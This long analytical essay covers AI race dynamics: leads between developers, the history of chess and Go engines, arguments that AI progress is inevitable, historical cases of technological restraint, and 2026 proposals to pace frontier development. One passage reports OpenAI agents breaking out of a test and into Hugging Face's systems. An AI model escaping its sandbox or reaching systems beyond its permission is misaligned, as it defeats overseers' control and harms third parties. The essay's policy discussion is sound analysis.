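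China's main national strategy for AI, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through existing industries and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. The government had also made no concerted effort to pool computing power for one large project, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt.

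This is good evidence against the claim that Beijing was racing to build superintelligence in early 2026. It is weaker evidence about what Beijing would do with more chips, because American export controls are part of the reason it doesn't have them. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though they spend far less on it than American companies do. A state can also keep its plans secret, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. A story that benefits the people who tell it may still be partly true, and some of them may believe it, as many Manhattan Project scientists believed that Germany was building an atomic bomb.

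Countries can also start a race because they mistakenly believe one is under way. If Washington speeds up because it expects Beijing to, Beijing may take that as a threat and speed up too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses this point to dispute the claim that racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does. Because racing makes an opponent more likely to race, a government cannot treat its opponent's behaviour as fixed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a two-country model to argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. The model gives each state one decision with two options. Its conclusion, like that of the two-developer example, depends on how likely and how harmful the states think a loss of control would be.

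Arbel and Tokson add that believing in a decisive advantage endangers whoever is leading the race. A country that thinks its rival is about to acquire an unbeatable weapon has a reason to attack before the weapon is finished, and that reason grows stronger as the case for winning the race becomes more convincing.

### How long a lead lasts

Being first is worth less if others soon catch up. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, until the Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested one in August 1949. Leads in AI have been shorter. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, and a competitor's model, Claude 3 Opus, passed it about a year later in a popular ranking based on users' votes. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it worked, but DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Epoch AI, a research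 group, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months since 2023.

Arbel and Tokson explain why such leads are short. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Even a company that publishes nothing shows its rivals that something can be done, so they know where to direct their own work. Rivals can also train a model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Much of a leader's research spending therefore helps the companies behind it.

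Some technological leads have lasted for decades. The leaders in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have kept their positions because rivals would need factories, enormous investment and practical knowledge that nobody has written down. Access to chips could give an AI company a similar advantage, because a rival can copy an idea in four months but cannot build several gigawatts of data centres in that time. Whoever can pay for computing power may therefore be most likely to keep a lead.

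Whether shorter leads make a race riskier depends on how much the prize shrinks with them. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by how much the teams care about winning. If the lead and the prize shrink in proportion, the leader is as careful as before, but if the lead shrinks while the prize stays large, the leader takes more risks. A company can be in the second situation even with no hope of permanent dominance, because every few months it can lose customers to whoever has the best model.

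Recursive self-improvement could make a narrow lead extremely valuable. Suppose two companies are four months apart. If AI capability on some measure doubles every four months, the leader's systems are always twice as capable as the follower's. If those systems speed up research until capability doubles every month, the same four-month lead makes them sixteen times as capable. Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress would accelerate like this for long, because returns to research usually diminish and hardware and electricity would become the limit. They expect competitors to catch up once their own systems begin to improve themselves. But the follower would still need four months to reach the point where the leader is now, and that could be decisive if the leader used the time to do something the follower could not undo.

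## Why people built chess machines that beat them

The companies and governments now pursuing more capable AI have several motives at once, so it is hard to tell which motive would be enough alone. The motives are easier to separate in computer chess, where curiosity, rivalry and money mattered at different times and to different people. People first proposed chess programs in the 1940s and are still improving them, even though the programs are now far stronger than any human player.

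### What Turing and Shannon wanted to find out

Alan Turing was interested in computer chess before any computer could play it. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*, a timeline of his life, notes that his 1945 proposal for an electronic calculator suggested that computers would play very good chess. In 1948 he and the economist David Champernowne worked out rules for choosing a move. No machine could yet run them, so Turing did the calculations with pencil and paper, taking more than half an hour per move, according to ChessBase's *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"*. The rules beat Champernowne's wife, a beginner, and lost to a colleague, Alick Glennie.

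Turing hoped that chess programming would help people understand how they think. In *Chess*, an essay published in 1953, he called his rules for choosing moves "a caricature of my own play" because he had derived them from watching his own thoughts as he played. Following the rules led to the same kinds of oversights that he made. In his notes on a game lost by following them, he wrote "Heads in the sand!" beside two of the moves and "Fiddling while Rome burns" beside one that took a pawn while Black closed in on White's king.

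Turing believed that people could program a machine to play chess better than they did, a question Ashby had taken up a year earlier. He compared the opposite view with the claim that no animal can swallow an animal heavier than itself. He believed both were false, and thought people accepted them partly because they felt there must be a slick proof and did not like to admit they could not see it. A machine might win simply by looking one move further ahead than a person could in the same time. He estimated that a man might need 45 seconds to count the 30 legal moves in a position and a machine one second, a much smaller lead than machines had in ordinary arithmetic.

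Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, admitted in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that the problem was "perhaps of no practical importance", but he hoped that solving it would open the way to more significant ones. He listed eight kinds of machine that might follow, including machines for translating languages, making military decisions and orchestrating melodies. Three others, for designing filters, designing switching circuits and routing telephone calls, would have been useful to his employer.

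Claude Shannon chose chess because its rules and goal are exact, its discrete moves suit a digital computer, and the problem is neither trivial nor too hard to solve. Most people also believed that playing well required thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by "thinking".

Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited Turing's essay, writes that people seem to have learned little or nothing about human thought from the projects leading up to Deep Blue, although Turing had hoped they would. Most of the improvement in play came from faster hardware. The linguist Noam Chomsky said that a computer beating a grandmaster was about as interesting as a bulldozer winning a weightlifting competition. But people kept building chess machines long after it was clear that they were learning little about human thought,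 so they must have had other reasons.

### Bets and prizes

One reason was that somebody had told them they couldn't. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, beat John McCarthy, who had co-written the Dartmouth proposal, in a game at a party. McCarthy replied that a computer program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet against it. *The History of Computer Chess*, a series on Chess.com, reports that the stake was £500, when Levy was earning £895 a year. McCarthy shared his side of the bet with their host, Donald Michie, and other AI researchers joined in later.

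For most of the decade Levy was in no danger of losing his bet. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes him as saying that no program was good enough to be worth a formal match until 1977, when it became time to "defend the human race against the coming invasion". In August 1978 he won the bet by beating CHESS 4.7, the best program of the day. The score was 3.5 to 1.5, according to Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)*. Eleven years later he lost all four games of a match against Deep Thought, a machine built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University.

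Programmers also competed with each other. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, had held a computer chess tournament every year since 1970, and Creative Computing (1977) reports that Levy had directed it since 1971. A world championship followed in 1974, and the Soviet program Kaissa won it. Each year, teams could see how far they had moved up or down in the standings, and they had a deadline for getting the next version working.

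In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin created a $100,000 prize for the first program to beat the world champion, with smaller awards along the way. The Chessprogramming wiki records that the five students who built Deep Thought received $10,000 in 1989, when it became the first machine to reach international master standard. Money can hardly have been the main attraction, since that is $2,000 each for years of work. The prize was probably more useful as a definition of success that everyone accepted. Winning it was also a real challenge, since in 1984 a panel of experts at an ACM conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player.

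### Deep Blue

IBM entered computer chess late in 1989, after Deep Thought and another machine from Carnegie Mellon had beaten well-known grandmasters. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, the company was attracted by the recognition that defeating the world champion would bring. It hired some of the Deep Thought team, including Feng-hsiung Hsu. EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* traces IBM's new machine, Deep Blue, to chess chips that Hsu had designed for his doctorate.

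Like Samuel's checkers program, Deep Blue looked some moves ahead and scored the positions it reached, broadly as Shannon had proposed. Shannon calculated that a machine playing out all roughly 10¹²⁰ possible games, at one every millionth of a second, would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. His example scoring rule gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement.

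The program then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself, a procedure called minimax. Suppose White has three moves, and Black's best replies to them lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6 for White. The program chooses the first move, even if the second could lead to +10 after a bad reply, because it assumes that Black will not make one.

Copeland puts Deep Blue's speed at 200 million positions a second. That is 36 billion positions in three minutes, roughly the average time for a move in a serious game. With about 30 legal moves in each position, examining every possibility would take the machine only seven moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. But it could skip most positions. Once it found a reply that made a move worse than an alternative it had already examined, it could skip the other replies to that move. In the best case this shortcut doubles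 how far ahead a program can search, to about fourteen moves, and Copeland gives fourteen as the furthest that Deep Blue searched.

Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat an earlier version of the chess computer Deep Blue by 4 to 2 in 1996. In May 1997 he lost to an improved version by 3.5 to 2.5, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion in a match. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three. *Silicon Champions of the Game* (Peterson, 1997) reports that Kasparov resigned the last game after barely more than an hour, having fallen into a trap. Six games are too few to show which side was stronger, and Kasparov was still ahead by 6.5 to 5.5 over the two matches together.

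Hsu and two colleagues shared the $100,000 Fredkin Prize. They told reporters that the worldwide debate about man and machine had surprised them. Hsu reminded people that "a computer is a tool" (Los Angeles Times, *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*).

It is much harder to say what IBM gained. The company provided the prize fund for the 1997 match itself, so the winner's share of $700,000 brought it no profit, and it never sold Deep Blue as a product. It received enormous publicity, but any estimate of its value would be largely guesswork. Accounts of the match often mention a rise in IBM's share price, but share prices in general were rising that spring. The best evidence of IBM's motive is that it refused Kasparov's request for another match and retired the machine. This suggests that it wanted recognition, which it already had, more than the strongest possible chess player.

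### How far engines have gone since

Chess players measure strength with a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. It counts a win as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0, and predicts a player's average score from the difference between two ratings. A player who is *d* points ahead should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

per game. Two equal players should each score 0.5.

In NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), a test version of the chess engine Stockfish played 500 games against Stockfish 15, which came out in 2022. It won 223, drew 234 and lost 43, a score of 68% when draws count as half a win. Under the Elo formula, that makes it about 131 rating points stronger than Stockfish 15, which was already far stronger than any human player.

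The volunteer-run CCRL rating list put Stockfish at about 3650 in November 2026. *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, at 2840. If the two ratings were directly comparable, Carlsen would expect to score less than one point in a hundred games against Stockfish.

Engine ratings cannot be compared directly with human ratings, because they come from separate pools. Engines earn theirs against engines and people earn theirs against people, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. Pohl (2026), who runs his own tests, fixes Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calls his unit the "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engines can no longer be given realistic ratings on the human scale. The choice of test also affects the gaps between engines. In the forum thread *Why is CCRL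 Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (2024), Graham Banks, a CCRL tester, explains that the top engines search so many moves ahead that they mostly draw with each other, which pushes their ratings closer together.

Handicap games are better evidence of the gap between people and engines. In August 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then the world's fifth-highest-rated player, played four games against Stockfish. He had help from an older engine in two games and an extra pawn in the other two, but lost each pair 1.5 to 0.5. In 2020 the Stockfish developers estimated that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core computer, would be an even match for the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time, or about seven seconds against two hours. Nobody has tested this estimate in a match, and the engine has had eight major releases since.

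### Who kept going, and at what cost

Volunteers do most of this work. A programmer submits an idea for improving Stockfish to Fishtest, a system that distributes test games among computers whose owners have offered spare processing time. Each computer downloads the current engine and the altered one, plays them against each other and sends back the results. The designer in the first section worked in a similar way, altering a scoring rule and counting wins, but with Fishtest a person usually thinks of the change.

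The number of games in a test depends on the results. The system compares two hypotheses, that the change makes no difference and that it brings a small gain, and stops when the results are about 19 times as likely under one as under the other. Large improvements pass quickly, but most of the easy ones have already been found. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1638* (2026) records a change that needed 434,784 games to pass its first stage. The changed version won 111,417 and lost 110,528, which is a score of 50.1%, or a gain of less than one Elo point.

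Most ideas for improving Stockfish, a free chess program, fail. For version 15, its team tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, and its supporters' computers played roughly a billion games in a year. But the small gains add up. The team measured an improvement of up to 46 points for version 18, and claimed up to 44 more when it announced version 19 in September 2026.

By the time Stockfish 16 came out in 2023, IBM had left computer chess and the companies that sold engines had fallen behind. The Stockfish team said that free and open-source projects now dominated top-level engine chess. Engines could already beat every human player, so making them stronger was no longer about winning those games. Stronger engines give players slightly more accurate analysis, but hardly anyone needs it, since a much older engine can already find mistakes that the best players miss. People can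 therefore improve a machine far beyond human ability without expecting to profit from it or having much practical need for it.

They still had rivals. In 2019 and again in 2020, Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that copied AlphaZero's method, beat Stockfish in the final of the leading engine championship. In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network, using an idea from programmers of Japanese chess. Competition may have mattered as well as curiosity, but it was unusually friendly. The latest Stockfish learned from hundreds of billions of positions that its makers had scored with a Leela network, and anyone may study either engine's code. In the racing models, these teams would have a very low *e*, because they would like to win but lose little if they don't.

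The work was also cheap. By November 2026 Fishtest had used more than 20,900 years of processor time, much of it on computers that would otherwise have been idle. Renting that time at a plausible price of two cents per core-hour would have cost about $3.7 million over thirteen years. A frontier developer spends many times as much on one model.

More importantly, a bad version of Stockfish only loses games. The volunteers who develop it never had to decide whether another 40 Elo points were worth a small chance of killing someone, so we can't infer much from their persistence about what they would have done if they had. Nobody had a reason to stop them either, because the project was cheap and harmless. A few hundred enthusiasts could not keep a project going in the same way if it cost billions and frightened other people.

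### Go

The history of Go is similar, though much shorter. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves instead of 30, so looking seven moves ahead means nearly three million times as many possibilities as in chess, which made Deep Blue's method hopeless. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned which moves to consider from the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, and DeepMind retired it from competition. The company applied AlphaGo's methods to other problems, much as Shannon had hoped to do with chess. Volunteers built free Go programs such as Leela Zero and KataGo, and kept improving them after they had surpassed every professional.

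Some players did lose something because of AlphaGo, though it put nobody in physical danger. Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, there would be an entity he could not defeat. He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean professional association, so AlphaGo may not have been his only reason. That December he played a farewell match against HanDol, a Korean program. He won the first game with a two-stone head start, lost the second on equal terms, and lost the third with the head start again.

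## Whether the drivers make more capable systems inevitable

Volunteers kept improving chess and Go programs with very little money and no human champion left to beat. AI developers share their curiosity, but also have enormous investments to repay and governments that are afraid of falling behind. These pressures can make further development seem unstoppable. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if people can invent a technology, somebody eventually will.

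### The argument

Spelled out, the reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. People can build systems far more capable than themselves.
2. Such a system is extremely valuable to whoever has it.
3. Nobody can stop everyone who is able to build one.
4. If one party holds back, another will therefore build it almost as soon.

One party's restraint would then change who builds the system and very little else.

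In January, Amodei (2026) came close to making the full case for inevitability in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the recipe for AI was so simple that its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". If one company did not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast", and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He did think democracies could achieve "a slight moderation" in AI development by denying autocracies advanced chips and the machines that make them, then using the resulting lead to build more carefully. He also rejected the belief that disaster was inevitable, calling it false and self-fulfilling.

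In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic incentives. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. In their view, the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it. The three run Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs, and the essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job there. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it shows what they want readers to do with the conclusion.

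It is plausible that superintelligence can be built, given what learning programs have already done, although nobody has built it yet. The assumption that it would be valuable to its owner is less certain than it looks, because a system the owner cannot control may be worthless to them or do them serious harm. People race to build such a system because they believe it will be valuable, and better evidence about the danger could change that belief.

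### What exactly is supposed to be inevitable

"Inevitable" can mean that more capable systems will arrive eventually, that they will arrive at about the present pace, or that they will arrive in their present form, as general agents that act on their own and can replace workers. People often argue that these systems will arrive eventually and then draw conclusions about their pace or form.

The claim that more capable systems will eventually arrive is the easiest to believe, partly because no delay could count against it. Barnett and colleagues support it with cases of simultaneous discovery. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same process for smelting aluminium on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power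 to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

These cases show that few inventors are indispensable. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when a society tries to restrain all its inventors at once, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. A list of inventions also leaves out what people could have invented but didn't.

Barnett and colleagues add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years of separate development, both had irrigation, currency and cities on a grid. But the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures and, as far as archaeologists know, never on a cart, probably because they had no large animals to pull one. How people use an idea depends on their circumstances, including their laws. Karpf (2026) makes a similar point about AI in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He thinks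 that technologies tend to develop in whatever direction makes money, but that regulation helps determine which direction that is.

Barnett and colleagues concede that delaying a transformative technology may be possible. They regard this as a minor exception, but timing is most of what matters for policy. In Bostrom's model of the timing problem, months or years of delay can be worth having even though superintelligence eventually arrives. Barnett and colleagues oppose delay because they expect automation to bring cures and abundance, but they would not need to argue that delay is undesirable if the pace were fixed. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that they also treat humanity's poor coordination as permanent, when it could improve.

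Their argument about form starts from an example. A vacuum cleaner helps a person clean a room, but the person still has to be there. A robot that does the whole job needs no one present, so a company could send a thousand robots to a thousand rooms. They conclude that autonomous systems will win any open competition. This assumes that no rule applies to all the competitors. Autopilots can land an airliner in fog, but regulators still require two pilots on large passenger flights, so an airline cannot undercut its rivals by flying without them. Such a rule is hard to keep if a competitor it doesn't cover can take the business.

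### Technologies that people held back

Barnett and colleagues find human reproductive cloning the hardest case. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and Chinese scientists announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. Dozens of countries have banned cloning human babies, but the United States has no federal ban, and a 2005 United Nations declaration on human cloning is not binding. Even so, as far as anyone knows, no cloned person has been born.

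Restraint on human cloning was easy because few people wanted a clone. Most of those who want children have other ways to get them, and Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, so trying the method on people would probably have caused many miscarriages and sick babies before producing a healthy one. Barnett and colleagues add that a country would wait decades for any competitive advantage, and that one generation of restraint is too short a test. They are right that the delay makes cloning a poor guide to AI, which brings in revenue at once. But their reply to the cloning objection narrows their thesis to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages.

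The recombinant-DNA moratorium is a closer parallel to AI because ambitious scientists badly wanted to do the experiments. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms, such as those giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when attendees at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into rules for the researchers it funded.

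As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the moratorium. Few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and most in the United States depended on the same public funder. The scientists also gave up little, since the pause lasted months and had a clear way to end. Compliance weakened when there was more to gain. In 1977 *Science* reported that a team in San Francisco, one of several racing to clone the gene for insulin, had used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. AI has even fewer leading developers than genetic engineering had laboratories, which should make agreement easier. But they answer to investors and customers, and no single funder can make all of them follow a rule.

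The ban on biological weapons shows what can happen when nobody checks compliance. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union had helped draft the treaty but secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

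The treaty had no inspectors, and a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. This supports the premise that nobody can stop everyone. But restraint by one side still made a difference, because the United States did not restart its programme, and there was one large arsenal of these weapons instead of two. American leaders could accept this because they had nuclear weapons and thought germs unreliable in battle. Governments expect far more from AI, so they would find it much harder to hold back if they suspected a rival of cheating. AI development is also only partly visible from outside, since satellite photographs can show a large data centre but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

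Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the proper test, since nothing else can replace them, and point out that many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. Nine countries now have them, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might within about a decade. Controls did not stop the weapons from being built, but they probably greatly affected who has them, mainly because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make and can be tracked.

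The attempt to restrict strong encryption collapsed within five years because anyone could copy the software over the internet. A trained AI model is likewise a file that a thief can copy, but training a frontier model takes a vast number of advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of these chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A limit on training would therefore be easier to enforce than a limit on models that have already leaked.

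Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, collected further cases in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. One is a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. Another is cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A single rich country could probably afford to do this, but nobody has done it on a large scale. She also lists the genetic modification of human embryos, which a Chinese scientist did in 2018 and went to prison for.

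Her list shows that people don't always build whatever is valuable. But in most of these cases, those who held back did not lose to someone who went ahead. A country that cools the planet shares the benefit with everyone else, and a company without a strep vaccine is at no disadvantage if its competitors don't have one either. The vaccine case may still offer some encouragement for restraining AI, because one national regulator affected research well beyond its borders, and most frontier AI developers are American.

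Nuclear power is also on her list. Barnett and colleagues reply that countries could give it up because they had coal and gas. Whether AI has such a substitute depends on what people want it for. An older model can do most of what a customer needs, but it serves a developer or an army poorly if a rival has a newer one.

### What the developers gave up in 2026

In September 2026, people inside the leading companies began to object publicly to the pace of their work. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough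 to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that democratic governments and developers together govern the pace of progress, and that the United States seek to coordinate with China while keeping its chip export controls. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that within nine hours the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace. Altman said progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

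OpenAI had already paused some work by then. In August, after its agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it paused parts of its frontier development. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it later said came "at a real competitive cost", without giving a figure. The interruption was short, and by 4 December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, called the latest frontier model.

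Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June. Amodei later said Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. On 30 November he announced that the company had moved the start of its next frontier model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. According to Mynavi News, it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, while smaller research projects continued.

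The engineer who writes Tech Trenches is unimpressed by the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic knew the original date or will see the training begin, so outsiders cannot check that a delay took place. The company had also mentioned the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, as a risk to investors. He still believes that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. He notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading, and that the shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought a delay would cost.

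These pauses show that the pace of development depends partly on decisions that a few executives can make, although six weeks will not decide whether superintelligence ever exists. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary from Freedom Bunker, quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" in a contest where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is half its lead. The pauses also suggest how much time an executive is willing to give up alone, which so far is weeks or a few months.

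### A waiting period and a ceiling

Amodei published the second part of his essay with the announcement of 30 November. He still thought that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", but he was now convinced that developers had to slow down. In January he had thought that only a slight moderation was feasible. He said that progress had since become faster and the dangers more acute, but he did not claim that enforcement had become easier.

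Dario Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and safe AI is possible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. This is a good question because such a pause would remove the first reason but leave the other two.

Amodei wants Congress to apply five principles to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models and could block dangerous ones. Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees. For 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a new model that was much more capable than earlier ones to help improve the next generation. A model that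 reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, or the authorities could stop its training or use.

The waiting period is supposed to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and Amodei compares it to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. If a developer took 180 days to get from one frontier model to the next and could do nothing useful while it waited, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle to between 240 and 270 days, cutting the pace by a quarter to a third. If AI systems shortened the work itself to 20 days, the same wait would make each cycle four to five and a half times as long. The rule would have the most effect when progress was fastest. Developers could keep working with their older models during the wait, though, so it would slow them less than these figures suggest. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, which on the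 same assumptions would slow a 180-day cycle by about 7%. The company itself decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt.

Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a proposal of their own. They want a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which society could raise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, starting with proof that they could monitor what their models were doing. OpenAI says it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. That commitment makes sense only if the company thinks it is possible not to build it.

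To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity is another way of expressing the prediction loss in scaling laws. If *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A perplexity of 7 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. The expression in the brackets is the loss, so Gopher's loss of 1.99 and Chinchilla's of 1.94 correspond to perplexities of about 7.3 and 7.0. The fixed 1.69 in DeepMind's formula corresponds to a minimum perplexity of about 5.4.

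Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute if every company uses the same text, but it is an odd way to measure how far a system exceeds people. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models, which no one considered superintelligent. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A limit based on perplexity alone would miss that progress, which may be why OpenAI wants other tests as well. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

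Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast on ways to slow AI down, compares safety checkpoints with speed limits. Checkpoints delay developers only for as long as they need to show that a model is safe, but a dangerous model would already exist by the time it is tested, and the tests may be unreliable. A speed limit would act earlier. The simplest version would cap the computing power a company can use to train one model, though better methods would let companies achieve more under the same cap.

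### Whether the leaders want rules that protect them

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reasoning that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a large developer can absorb but a business with many small custom models cannot. A $5 million audit would take less than 0.01% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October, but all the revenue of many start-ups.

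Sacks had accused Anthropic of the same thing in October 2025. Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that the company's leaders were sincere. They may well be, but sincere people can still propose rules that suit them. Karpf grants that Amodei's worry may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

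The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. Amodei would exempt companies well behind the frontier, so most of the businesses Sacks mentions would never need an audit. The waiting period would help companies that are catching up, because only the leader would have to wait. Amodei also opposes weakening companies' liability for harm and wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, neither of which would help Anthropic. The charge fits audits better, since they would add to the costs of any newcomer that reached the frontier. But drug trials also favour large companies, and few people would abolish them for that reason.

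Companies' actions on actual bills are better evidence than their essays. In September, OpenAI said it wanted a national law to include independent assessments. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that the company had also tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI may prefer one national standard to many state ones, and it may also find it easier to support a law that hasn't been drafted than a specific bill.

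Sacks has also asked why companies need government permission to slow down, and Bolt (2026) endorses the challenge in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Companies don't need permission, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have slowed down without it. But a company acting alone cannot slow down its competitors, and as the example of two developers with one prize showed, caution can be a losing choice unless both are cautious. It is fair to ask companies to do more by themselves, but that does not remove the need for a common rule.

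### Rivals, governments and enforcement

Google did not pause when its rivals did. Freedom Bunker reports that the company released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google DeepMind's Hassabis had backed a slower pace in September, and he later endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. Google's releases fit the premise that others will carry on, but the models were probably well advanced before September, so the releases are weak evidence of how Google would respond to a longer pause by its rivals.

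OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators and give them offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei encourages such imitation by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. Mowshowitz finds that neither company has fully kept the promise of employee-like access, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. Restraint by one company can therefore influence others, though companies may not fully keep their commitments.

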